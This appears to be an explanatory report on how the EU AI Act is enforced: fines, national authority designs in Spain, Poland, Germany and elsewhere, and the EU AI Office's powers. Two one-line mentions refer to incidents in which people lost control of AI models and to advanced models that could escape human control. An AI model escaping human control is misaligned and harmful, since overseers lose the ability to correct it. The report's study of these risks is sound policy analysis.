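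Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still endanger people. For instance, a programme that monitors students during online exams might meet every accuracy requirement yet repeatedly flag students with involuntary movements for cheating. After consulting the relevant fundamental-rights body, the authority can order the provider to remove the risk. The provider must make the correction throughout the EU.

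This power reduces the certainty that companies expect from a completed assessment. But legislators and standards writers can't foresee every harm, and students would remain exposed if an authority had to wait for a new standard. The Commission must decide whether each order is justified, which gives companies some protection against overreach by a national authority. Article 82 sets no deadline for that decision.

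Article 83 offers a shorter procedure for simple breaches such as a missing CE mark, declaration or registration, many of which an inspector can find without testing the system. The authority tells the provider to fix the breach within a set period, and restricts sales or orders a recall if the provider doesn't.

### What a breach can cost

Fines come on top of an order to correct or withdraw a system. Article 99 sets three upper limits, each with a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover:

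- €35 million or 7% for a banned practice
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority or notified body

The limit is the higher figure in each pair for large companies and the lower figure for small and medium-sized firms. Except for banned practices, the 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to *small mid-caps*, companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

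| Breach | Large company, €2 billion turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million turnover | Small firm, €20 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €140 million | €35 million | €1.4 million |
| Most other duties | €60 million | €3 million | €600,000 |
| False or incomplete information | €20 million | €1 million | €200,000 |

If the small firm in the table had sold the biased hiring tool, it would face a fine of at most €600,000. Without the special rule, the limit would be €15 million, three quarters of its annual turnover. A mid-cap faces a much larger maximum fine for a banned practice, up to 35% of its turnover.

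Actual fines can be far below the maximum. The authority must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it harmed, whether the company acted deliberately, and whether it reported the problem itself. It must also consider any fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same breach. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. In some countries, the courts impose the fines.

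Article 99's list of duties for the 3% tier doesn't include incident reporting under Article 73, so the penalty for a provider that hides an incident will depend largely on national law. The 2026 amendment added the duty to share information along the supply chain to the list. This could cover the language model developer if it withholds information that the software firm needs.

### Where an authority without a laboratory can turn

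An authority may have lawyers and product inspectors but nobody who can design a test for bias. It can hire a laboratory or university to do this, and if the company broke the rules, national law may allow the authority to reclaim the full cost. Otherwise, the authority pays. An authority with a small budget could therefore hesitate to test a system unless it was already fairly sure of finding a violation.

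The European Commission's *Article 84* page sets out the Commission's duty to designate at least one *Union AI testing support structure*. These facilities are to test AI systems when authorities request it, develop new methods of analysis and give independent advice. According to a recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*, they should support enforcement and strengthen the member states' capacities. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any, so national authorities can't yet count on one.

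The scientific panel, by contrast, is active. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced its 60 independent experts in June. They serve two-year terms and advise national authorities as well as the AI Office. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models.

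Most of the experts are academics and specialise mainly in general-purpose models and their risks. They could help an authority judge whether a language model caused the bias in a hiring tool, but they can't replace a laboratory that runs the tests. Member states may have to pay for the experts' advice, at the same rate the Commission pays.

Article 74 also lets authorities propose joint investigations, with each other or with the Commission, into categories of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in at least two member states. The AI Office must help coordinate these investigations. The Finnish authority could, for example, work with a French authority that supplies the testers and a Spanish one that visits the software firm.

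### What authorities can enforce now

Authorities have had most of these powers since 2 August 2026, but many of the duties they will enforce don't apply yet. They can already act against banned practices, which were the subject of Denmark's first inspections. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have also covered AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

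The duty to be open about the use of AI has applied since August 2026. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, for example, and companies must label deepfakes. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic content. Providers of systems on sale before August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

The high-risk requirements that the Finnish authority would enforce against the hiring tool do not apply until December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products do not apply until August 2028. Older systems can stay exempt, so an inspector will first have to find out when the provider sold the first unit.

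It is less clear when incident reporting becomes mandatory. The amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems, but Article 73, which covers incident reporting, still applies from August 2026. Only providers of high-risk systems have to report, and the rules that define these systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a provider can argue that it doesn't have to report incidents before then. Until the high-risk rules apply, a job applicant who suspects bias in a hiring tool will usually have to rely on equality or data protection law.

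## The case for one lead authority in each country

A member state can name several market surveillance authorities, but some governments want a single body to do most of the supervision, mainly because few people know how to examine an AI system.

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires an authority's staff to collectively understand AI technology, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Poland's government argued in the *Uzasadnienie*, the explanatory memorandum to its AI bill, that if it divided the work among existing regulators, each would need all of this expertise and they would compete for the same few specialists. With one specialist in each of the seven fields, ten authorities would need 70 people, while a single authority could start with seven. The real difference would be smaller, since one person may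 cover two fields and a busy authority needs more than seven people.

A single authority is also easier to find. A rejected job applicant wouldn't have to work out which of several regulators is responsible for the software, and a firm that sells one ranking tool to supermarkets, banks and universities could put its questions to one office. A country's single point of contact partly meets this need. But *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) notes that the Act doesn't explicitly define the contact point's tasks, so it might do little more than forward questions to other regulators.

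A single lead authority should also interpret the law the same way in every sector. For example, the rule that a provider must use suitable data applies to both hiring tools and credit-scoring tools. Two regulators could interpret it differently, and a firm selling both tools would have to follow both interpretations. A single authority would avoid this conflict, but if it got the rule wrong, the mistake would affect every sector it supervised.

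### Spain founded an agency before the AI Act existed

Spain's parliament authorised the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) in the budget law for 2022. The government adopted the agency's statute, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), a year before the AI Act entered into force. AESIA has its own legal personality and manages its own affairs, but belongs to the digital ministry. Besides supervising AI, it advises organisations, trains people and raises awareness, according to AESIA's *Información Institucional*.

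AESIA opened its offices in A Coruña in February 2025 (ESMARTCITY, 2025). Its governing council includes six ministry representatives. Until the agency has a budget approved by law, the ministry pays its costs under a transitional rule cited in BOE (2025).

In August 2026 the government authorised AESIA to commit about €6.7 million to agreements and outside services between 2026 and 2028. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026) lists the items, which don't make up the agency's whole budget:

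| Purpose | Total for 2026–2028 |
|---|---|
| Administrative support | €2.25 million |
| University chairs in AI | €2 million |
| Regulatory sandbox | €1.53 million |
| Tests in real-world settings | €300,000 |
| Agreement with CiTIUS, a university research centre | €300,000 |
| Agreement on AI security | €200,000 |
| Other services | €155,000 |

A *regulatory sandbox* is a controlled setting in which companies try out AI systems under an authority's guidance. Spain's digital ministry ran one before the AI Act required one. AESIA is to run the national sandbox, with spending planned to start in 2027.

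The sandbox is part of a bill that the Spanish government sent to parliament in May 2026. The bill makes AESIA the single point of contact and the main authority for AI in employment, education and biometrics (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana*, 2026). It also sets the fines, which only an act of parliament can do. In June the bill was still open to amendment, and AEDAF (2026), an association of tax advisers, was proposing changes.

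AESIA's early start therefore gave Spain time to prepare, but as of mid-2026 the country still had no complete system of penalties. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) announced that the agency has set up an ideas laboratory, with an advisory committee of experts from universities, business, civil society and public administration. The laboratory may improve the agency's advice, but it is not evidence that a dedicated agency enforces the law better. Denmark, which gave the job to an existing agency, has already carried out inspections.

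### Italy gave the work to two existing agencies

Italy was the first member state to pass a national law implementing the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute. Law 132/2025 took effect on 10 October 2025. It makes the national cybersecurity agency (ACN) the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) the notifying authority.

This division has an advantage over putting everything in one office. If an ACN inspector finds that a notified body overlooked an obvious fault, the inspector doesn't have to criticise a colleague who approved that body.

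Pinto expects existing authorities to benefit from their experience, while new ones may lose time organising themselves. But a new authority can arrange its staff and procedures around the AI Act from the start. ACN's cybersecurity background should help it judge whether an AI system can withstand an attack, which is one of the Act's requirements. It may first have to recruit people with different skills to find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages women.

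### Poland created a commission with sector regulators on it

Poland's bill passed the Sejm on 11 June 2026. The Senate, the upper house, proposed amendments, and the Sejm accepted some of them on 3 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliament adopted Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The president signed the law three weeks later, as Polskie Radio's *Poland to launch AI testing 'sandbox'* (2026) reported.

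Poland's new law, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), creates the Commission on the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence. The Commission is the country's market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and it can fine companies and run a regulatory sandbox. It has seven members. The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and the chair appoints two deputies after an open competition. The consumer protection office, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms office each name one of the other four members.

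The Polish Commission decides by simple majority, so the four members from existing regulators can outvote the chair and deputies. That gives sector regulators a good deal of influence over a body the government created to avoid dividing the work among them.

The Polish government believed that EU law barred the digital minister from supervising AI, because the authority must be independent of the government. But the minister's ministry provides the Polish Commission's office and staff, who can carry out many of its tasks but cannot decide cases. The first chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, was a deputy director at the same ministry when she became a candidate (Łozińska, 2026, *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*).

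The law caps the new body's cost to the state budget at 9.3 million zlotys in 2026 and 23.7 million, about €5.5 million, in 2027. The cap rises by less than 2% in 2028, the first full year of rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. If spending is likely to exceed the cap, the chair must cut costs. The government may have saved money by avoiding duplication, but it has left the body little room to grow as its workload increases.

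A single authority gives companies one place to take their questions. For 150 zlotys, about €35, a firm can ask the Polish Commission how the law applies to its product, for instance whether software that only reformats CVs is high-risk. The Commission must answer within 30 days, or 60 in especially complicated cases, and its opinion binds it and other state bodies. It can correct a mistaken opinion later, but a firm that relied on the opinion must not suffer for doing so. It publishes its opinions without names or trade secrets, so other firms can learn from them. Appeals against its fines all go to one court in Warsaw, where judges can also build up experience.

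If the Polish Commission misses the deadline, the firm's own interpretation counts as the official opinion. This protects companies from slow officials, but it could also bind an overloaded authority to an interpretation that nobody had checked.

The Sejm appointed Krzypkowska on 18 September 2026, and she wanted to deal first with the labelling of deepfakes, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). Three days earlier, she had announced that the first inspections would cover systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in pictures, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reported that complaints were arriving by the end of the month. By early November, 15 months after the EU's deadline for naming authorities, the Polish Commission (Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa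 Sztucznej Inteligencji) had held its first meeting and was taking complaints online.

### Cyprus, Lithuania and Hungary

Smaller countries may have more reason to concentrate the work, because they have fewer specialists to share out. The Future of Life Institute lists three that chose existing offices:

| Country | Market surveillance and single point of contact | Notifying authority |
|---|---|---|
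| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Commissioner of Communications |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | Innovation Agency |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | National Accreditation Authority |

Cyprus went furthest, giving all three roles to one commissioner. A testing company, a software firm and a dissatisfied job applicant can all turn to the same office, but that office may later have to investigate a failure by an assessor it approved. Lithuania, Hungary and Italy avoid this by separating the roles. Hungary's government decree also puts a minister in charge of market surveillance, an arrangement Poland's government thought EU law did not allow.

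Data protection authorities wanted the leading role. In July 2024 their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, recommended them as supervisors of high-risk AI and as single points of contact, citing their independence and their experience with related questions. A year later Pinto examined 14 national designs, some still drafts, and found that nine gave data protection authorities a share of market surveillance but only one made them the contact point. Italy, Lithuania and Poland gave them neither role, though Poland's data protection office helps choose the Polish Commission's deputy chairs.

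### Lead authorities still share the work

In every country, the AI Act assigns some systems to other supervisors. Unless a state decides otherwise, the authorities that already inspect regulated products also supervise the AI in them, and the financial supervisor oversees high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services. For AI used in policing, border control and the courts, the state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets similar conditions. The lead authority would therefore normally supervise the CV-sorting tool, but not the cancer analyser or a bank's credit-scoring software.

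Spain's bill keeps existing authorities in charge of machinery, toys, vehicles and medical devices, and assigns supervision of some other uses to the data protection agency and the judicial council. Poland's law requires the Polish Commission to cooperate with many bodies, including the financial supervisor and the patent office. The government expects sector authorities to help supervise high-risk systems in areas such as medicine, transport and border control once it has drafted further rules.

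These overlaps make it hard to count how many countries have concentrated the work. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) classifies 30 European countries. About two thirds, including Italy, spread enforcement across existing sector authorities, and eight centralise it, with Spain as the leading example. But the eight also include Germany, which combines a lead agency with sector supervisors, and the Netherlands, where a draft law divides the work among ten authorities, while Cyprus, where one commissioner has all three roles, is not among them. The figures suggest that most governments prefer to share the work, but a country's category is a poor guide to who would inspect a particular product.

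### Whether one authority can understand every field

The main objection to a lead authority is that it would understand the software but not the medicine, banking or policing in which people use it. If the cancer analyser misses 3% of tumours, an AI specialist can measure that rate and check whether it is higher for some groups of patients. But deciding whether 3% is acceptable requires knowing how often pathologists miss tumours and what a late diagnosis does to a patient. A specialist may also find that credit-scoring software rejects many young borrowers, but not know whether young borrowers default more often.

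Defenders of a single lead authority can reply that it can draw on other bodies for knowledge of particular fields. Most states already employ people who understand medical devices and banks, but people who can test AI systems are rarer, so it makes sense to keep them together. The chair of the Polish Commission can invite other public bodies and outside experts to advise at its meetings, without a vote. The Commission's four members from existing regulators come from consumer protection, broadcasting, telecoms and finance. None of them comes from medicine or policing, so in those fields the Commission will depend on how much time other offices can spare.

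A second reply is that EU law already leaves most of these difficult cases to supervisors who know the field. But this weakens the argument about scarce experts, because the medical device authority then also needs people who can test AI. A lead authority could lend its own specialists if it has enough. The case for one lead authority is stronger in hiring and education, where no experienced product inspectorate would otherwise supervise AI.

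## The case for sector regulators with a coordinator

Medical devices, lifts and banks already have supervisors who know them well. Some governments therefore leave AI in these fields to those supervisors and appoint a coordinator to help them and keep their decisions consistent. Germany chose this design in a law that took effect on 29 July 2026.

### Why the product's supervisor should judge its AI

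Suppose the AI that controls a lift's doors detects passengers a fifth of a second late. Whether this is dangerous depends on how fast and how hard the doors close, and on whether a mechanical sensor also stops them. A lift inspector could judge this, but someone who examined only the software couldn't. Germany's federal government argued in its reply to the Bundesrat, the upper house, which represents the state governments, that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the product that contains it, so a single authority should assess both (Bundesregierung, 2026).

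Companies also keep the supervisor they know. Otherwise a manufacturer of diagnostic devices would have to explain the same device to two offices, which might give it conflicting orders. In Germany that supervisor also enforces the AI Act's bans and transparency duties for the products it supervises. The Bundesrat wanted one federal agency to enforce all the bans, because state inspectors would need extra expertise. The government refused because it wanted each company to deal with only one authority in its sector.

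A sector regulator also has powers under its own laws. Even before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a medical device authority can act against a dangerous device under medical device law. A separate AI authority that found a fault in the device would have to pass the case to the device authority.

A coordinator can lend its AI specialists to sector regulators, which can ease the competition for specialists that Poland's government feared. An office that inspects lifts may see only a few AI cases a year, so it can borrow a specialist for those instead of hiring one.

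Germany also had a practical reason for using existing regulators. In the bill it sent to parliament in March, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the government explained that it had considered one authority for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty with the states, but rejected the idea mainly because it would have taken too long. Germany still missed the EU's deadline by almost a year. Saving time is a good reason to start with existing regulators, but not to keep them forever.

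### How Germany divides the work

The new law, known as KI-MIG (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), makes the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority wherever the law names no other. The agency, which regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways, will therefore supervise many uses that no product inspectorate supervised before. Its own announcement (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) mentions critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers. The agency is also the single point of contact.

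The law gives several kinds of AI to other authorities:

- **Regulated products:** the authority that already inspects the product, often a state one.
- **Financial services:** BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, if the AI is directly connected with a regulated financial activity. The law lists 25 kinds of firm, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding platforms.
- **State and municipal bodies:** an authority chosen under that state's law.
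- **Media:** an authority chosen under state law, if a media company uses AI for journalism or advertising.

A chamber within the Federal Network Agency supervises high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control, the courts and elections, except where state bodies use it. Its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, who decide by majority and may not take instructions. Staff working for the chamber answer only to its members. Critics dispute whether this makes the chamber independent enough. It can examine whether a face recognition system meets the AI Act's requirements, but not whether the police were right to use it on a particular suspect.

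The agency also runs the coordination centre. The centre advises other authorities on complex decisions if they ask, and encourages them to answer common legal questions in the same way. For example, toy and lift inspectors should agree on what counts as suitable training data. The centre can consult outside experts and set up a joint committee of federal and state authorities. It can't overrule a state authority because, in the German federal government's view, the constitution forbids a federal agency from deciding for a state one.

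People can complain without understanding this division. They can write to the agency's central complaints office, which forwards the complaint to the responsible authority and tells the sender which authority that is. If they write directly to the responsible authority, it must send the agency a copy. The agency should therefore be able to notice when complaints in Bavaria and Bremen concern the same software. The law sets no deadline for forwarding a complaint.

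If a German authority finds a fault that also affects other EU countries, it must inform them and the Commission through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, not through the single point of contact.

#### When the Finance Ministry can take over a case

If the Federal Network Agency suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act with an AI system that serves tax administration, it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers. The agency can set a reasonable deadline, but if there is no agreement by then, the case passes to the ministry. The ministry can therefore take over a case against an office under its own control by withholding its agreement.

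The government's bill points out that market surveillance must not breach tax secrecy or influence how tax authorities do their work. But another clause in the law requires tax authorities to hand over protected data if a market surveillance authority shows it needs them. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to let the ministry decide the case. Influence is a more serious concern, since an order to stop using an AI system could disrupt tax collection, but a court could also settle that dispute.

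### Four German cases

| AI system | Who checks it before sale | Who supervises it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CV-sorting tool at a supermarket chain | The provider | Federal Network Agency |
| Credit-scoring software at a bank | The provider | BaFin |
| Face recognition for the Federal Police | The chamber, or the provider if it follows suitable standards in full | The chamber |
| Analyser that looks for cancer cells | A notified body | The authority that already inspects diagnostic devices |

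The Federal Network Agency supervises AI hiring tools even when a bank uses them. The Bundesrat objected that banks would have two AI supervisors and would repeatedly have to ask which one was responsible. The Bundesregierung replied that choosing employees and granting loans involve very different risks, and that BaFin would otherwise have to build expertise far outside finance. This division fits the principle that each supervisor should judge what it knows, but it weakens the promise that companies can keep a single familiar supervisor.

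If a city government uses the same tool to fill its own vacancies, the state's authority supervises that use. One tool can therefore have several supervisors in Germany, depending on who bought it.

Responsibility is clear when a bank uses credit-scoring software to decide on loans. An online shop that scores its customers before letting them pay later would normally fall to the Federal Network Agency, because it isn't one of the listed financial firms. Software that helps a bank manage its overall risk is harder to assign to an authority. The government expects authorities to settle borderline cases quickly, although the law has no special procedure for this.

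The choice of authority can also affect how soon an order takes effect. A company must obey an order from BaFin even while challenging it. The law has a similar rule for certain medical devices and radio equipment, but none for hiring tools. Those fall under general German administrative law, where a challenge normally suspends an order unless the authority declares it immediately enforceable. A company might therefore have to stop using a biased credit score sooner than an equally biased hiring tool.

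The chamber supervises face recognition only if a federal body, such as the Federal Police, uses it. State forces do most policing in Germany, and each state chooses the authority that supervises its own police. None of these supervisors can fine the police, because the law exempts public bodies from fines. Before taking measures against a public body, the supervisor must let the office that oversees that body comment. In an emergency the supervisor can usually skip this step, but not if the public body is a law enforcement authority.

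The manufacturer of the cancer analyser deals with the inspectors it already knows. If the inspectors can't tell why the AI misses some tumours, they can ask the coordination centre for help, but they still decide whether the analyser is safe enough to stay on sale.

### Who designates German notified bodies

For AI in regulated products, the authority that already designates assessors under the product law also designates them under the AI Act. A testing company that wants to assess AI in medical devices therefore applies to the same office as for ordinary medical devices. The enacted law doesn't make the Federal Network Agency a notifying authority, although earlier drafts and some online trackers list it as one.

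Under a new arrangement for biometric systems, set out in the Bundesgesetzblatt, assessors are to be designated by Germany's market surveillance authority for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Germany has yet to name that authority, so the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, designates the assessors until it does. The national accreditation body, DAkkS, examines the assessors and monitors them afterwards. The designating authority can attach conditions to an approval or set a time limit on it.

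The Bundesrat thought the bill left a gap because it named no notifying authority for other sensitive uses, such as hiring. The government disagreed because providers assess these systems themselves, and a company that wants an outside check can hire an assessor that isn't a notified body. But if the Commission later extends compulsory outside assessment to hiring tools, Germany will have to decide who designates the assessors.

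### Finland, Ireland, France and the Netherlands

Other countries also rely on existing authorities, but have chosen different coordinators:

| Country | Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Existing authorities, with the transport and communications agency Traficom as single point of contact | Law 1377/2025, in force since January 2026 |
| Ireland | 15 authorities, with a national AI Office to coordinate them | Authorities named, office planned |
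| France | Existing authorities, with the consumer protection authority DGCCRF as coordinator | Bill |
| Netherlands | Ten authorities | Draft law |

Ireland's plan comes closest to combining sector regulators with a specialised AI body. A new office can recruit people for this work, but it will have to win the cooperation of 15 authorities that are older and know their fields better.

France would make DGCCRF the coordinator. It has long experience of inspecting companies and investigating misleading sales and unsafe products, but it will need others to explain how AI affects policing or medicine. Its role is separate from that of INESIA, France's institute for evaluating advanced AI.

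The legal status of a supervisory arrangement matters as much as its design. An authority named only in a bill can't yet impose the AI Act's fines, though it may still be able to act under consumer, product or data protection law.

### Hamburg's constitutional objection

An early German draft also put state bodies under the supervision of the Federal Network Agency. Hamburg objected in autumn 2025 that this violated the constitution, under which the states run their own administration. The states are largely responsible for schools, the police and the courts.

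The federal government based the draft mainly on its power to make laws about the economy. Hamburg's data protection commissioner replied that this power might cover a state body that develops AI for sale, but not a school authority or police force that uses AI only for its own work, because such a body doesn't take part in any market.

The bill of March 2026 met this objection by leaving the supervision of state bodies to the states. By then the federal government had adopted similar reasoning. When the Bundesrat called for central supervision, the government replied that it had serious constitutional doubts about a federal agency supervising state bodies. It also rejected a request to give the states 12 months to prepare, because the Federal Network Agency would have had to supervise state bodies in the meantime.

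Hamburg agreed that uniform supervision would be better in the long run, but thought it required a treaty between the federation and the states or a change to the constitution. The Federal Network Agency now says states may delegate supervision to it. The law doesn't contain the treaty clause the Bundesrat requested, so a state that wants to delegate will first have to settle the legal basis.

### Fragmentation

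The TÜV-Verband welcomed the law for concentrating supervision at the Federal Network Agency. The Bundesrat had viewed this design very differently. It feared that many state authorities would interpret the AI Act in different ways, examine the same systems repeatedly and compete for scarce specialists.

In Germany, one state often develops tax software that tax offices in all 16 states then use. If the software contains AI, up to 16 authorities could examine it and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority in the state that developed the software should decide for all of them, as long as the other states used it unchanged. The government promised to consider this, but the final law has no such rule.

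The Bundesrat also wanted the coordination centre to study a general principle of "one checks for all". The government refused, and left open whether the states could agree on such a system among themselves. For now, the centre can encourage 16 authorities to share one test report but can't require them to accept the result.

Hamburg found a contradiction in the government's reasoning. The government had refused to give sensitive uses such as policing to the data protection commissioner, partly because several authorities would then compete for AI specialists and might interpret the law differently. Hamburg argued that dividing regulated products among many authorities, as the government was doing, created the same problems. The government can answer that existing product inspectors already understand the products, whereas it considered data protection authorities inexperienced in product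 regulation. That explains the different treatment, but the authorities would still have to compete for AI specialists.

Hamburg also doubted that companies had just one familiar supervisor to keep. Many products already fall under several laws, such as those on safety, waste, ecodesign and radio interference, which different authorities enforce. The advantage of keeping a familiar supervisor is therefore clearest for companies such as banks, which have one main supervisor, and smaller for makers of ordinary electrical goods.

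The coordination centre answers only part of this criticism. The cost tables in the government's bill allow for 6,400 working hours a year, or about four full-time posts, although the centre can also hire outside experts. The centre mostly helps when an authority asks, and Hamburg warned that medical device inspectors might not be able to tell whether a product contained AI or ordinary software. Inspectors who don't recognise the AI won't ask for help. Training could reduce this problem, and the law requires the centre to provide it where needed.

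### Cost

The Bundesregierung estimated what the law would cost public authorities:

| | Federation | States and municipalities |
|---|---|---|
| Each year | €15.9 million | €33.1 million |
| Once, at the start | €4.0 million | €28,000 |

Market surveillance by the states is the largest item, at €26.1 million a year. The Federal Network Agency needs 43 posts, and BaFin's supervision costs about €2.1 million a year. Cooperation between authorities accounts for about €6.9 million, or 14% of the annual total. A single authority would avoid some of this expense, but it would still have to consult data protection and cybersecurity offices.

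The Bundesrat called the estimate of the states' start-up costs unrealistic. The estimate comes to €1,750 per state, although some states have to create new structures to supervise their own public bodies. The Bundesrat also said that the states had too little time to make sound estimates, and it wanted the federal government to pay.

The government stood by its figures. It had surveyed states that carry out 76.5% of state market surveillance and extrapolated from their answers. It saw no concrete evidence that the result was wrong, and argued that the constitution requires each level of government to pay for its own tasks. The annual estimate therefore has some basis, but the start-up figure is hard to believe for states that must hire staff and buy equipment.

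The government published no comparable estimate for a single central authority, so these figures don't show that sector regulators cost more. A central authority would also need inspectors, laboratories and people who understand medical devices and lifts, so some of the €49 million would move from one budget to another.

The law requires the government to evaluate the arrangement by late January 2028 and again by July 2029. The first deadline comes eight weeks after the high-risk rules for hiring and credit scoring take effect, and about six months before the high-risk rules for regulated products do. The first evaluation can therefore show whether the authorities work well together, but not yet whether product inspectors are good at judging high-risk AI.

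## The case for supervision by the EU's AI Office

A chatbot from a large American developer can reach all 27 member states on the same day. If every country investigated it separately, the developer would answer the same questions 27 times, and each authority would need people who can examine one of the world's most advanced AI models. The European Commission therefore proposed that its own AI Office supervise such systems for the whole Union. The amendment of July 2026 largely enacted this proposal.

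### One inquiry instead of 27

The Office already supervises general-purpose models, so it employs people who know how developers build and test them. In slides circulated by the Council of the European Union, the Commission argued that a growing number of AI systems run on such models and that supervising those systems takes the same expertise.

The Commission also expected to need fewer people than national authorities would. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated that the new work would take 53 full-time posts, 15 of which the Commission could fill with existing staff. If national authorities kept the work, they would need a total of 117 posts, according to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of answers to member states. That is about four people per country, too few to cover every kind of expertise the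 work requires. Both estimates come from the Commission, however, which stood to gain the power to supervise.

The European Commission also argued that it could enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act more coherently if it supervised the AI on the largest online platforms. It already supervises these platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, under the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over the AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The AI Act now bans AI that makes such images without consent, so a similar case could fall under both laws.

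However, the Commission may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees, according to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission may therefore have to ask for the same document twice.

### Powers over general-purpose models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. The most advanced models are classed as having *systemic risk* because they could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or by escaping human control. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against intruders and report serious incidents.

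The Office has had four main powers to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026:

- **Article 91:** request documents and information.
- **Article 92:** evaluate a model, and demand access to it for that purpose.
- **Article 93:** require the provider to comply or reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101:** fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

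The AI Office's powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, and refusing a request for information is itself punishable, as Stan reported. The Office can evaluate a model if it can't tell from the documents whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can also interview a company's staff, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026).

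Since August, the AI Office has been able to insist on access. Before then, access depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI granted the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament about its Claude Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP).

The AI Office plans to start with technical talks with providers rather than orders and fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. Talks can fix a problem faster than a legal dispute, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the Office is persuading a company or letting it delay. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

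### Powers over AI systems

The amended Article 75(1) makes the Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first contains systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or by another company in its corporate group. The second contains systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

The law makes four exceptions to the first group:

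- AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices
- high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions
- high-risk AI for the administration of justice

In these fields, legislators preferred national supervisors who know the sector. The third exception is badly drafted. It covers only systems that fall under Article 74(6), which deals with financial supervision, so it is unclear what the exception means for the police. None of the exceptions applies to AI on very large platforms.

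For the systems it supervises, the Office has the ordinary powers of a market surveillance authority. Articles 75a to 75d add detail and some limits. The Office can ask for information by *simple request* or require it by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be truthful. The Office can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it and keep relevant data.

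During an inspection in the EU, officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures aren't arbitrary or excessive, but can't demand the Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful.

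If the Office suspects a breach, it can open an investigation. The company may offer commitments, such as adding an age check to its chatbot, and the Office can make them binding and close the case. Otherwise the Office sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it access to the file before deciding. It must publish the main content of its decisions, including any fines.

A company that ignores an order can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine or daily penalty.

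The Office can impose fines from the 3% tier for more kinds of breach than national authorities can. It can do so for a breach of any applicable duty, including those missing from the list in Article 99, such as incident reporting.

### Two chatbots on one model

Suppose an American developer offers a chatbot built on its own language model. A start-up in Vilnius licenses the same model and sells a similar chatbot across the EU. Neither chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine, although the AI Act has required this disclosure since August 2026.

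The AI Office supervises the American developer's chatbot, while national authorities such as Lithuania's Communications Regulatory Authority and Germany's Federal Network Agency supervise the start-up's. The Office also supervises the language model inside both chatbots.

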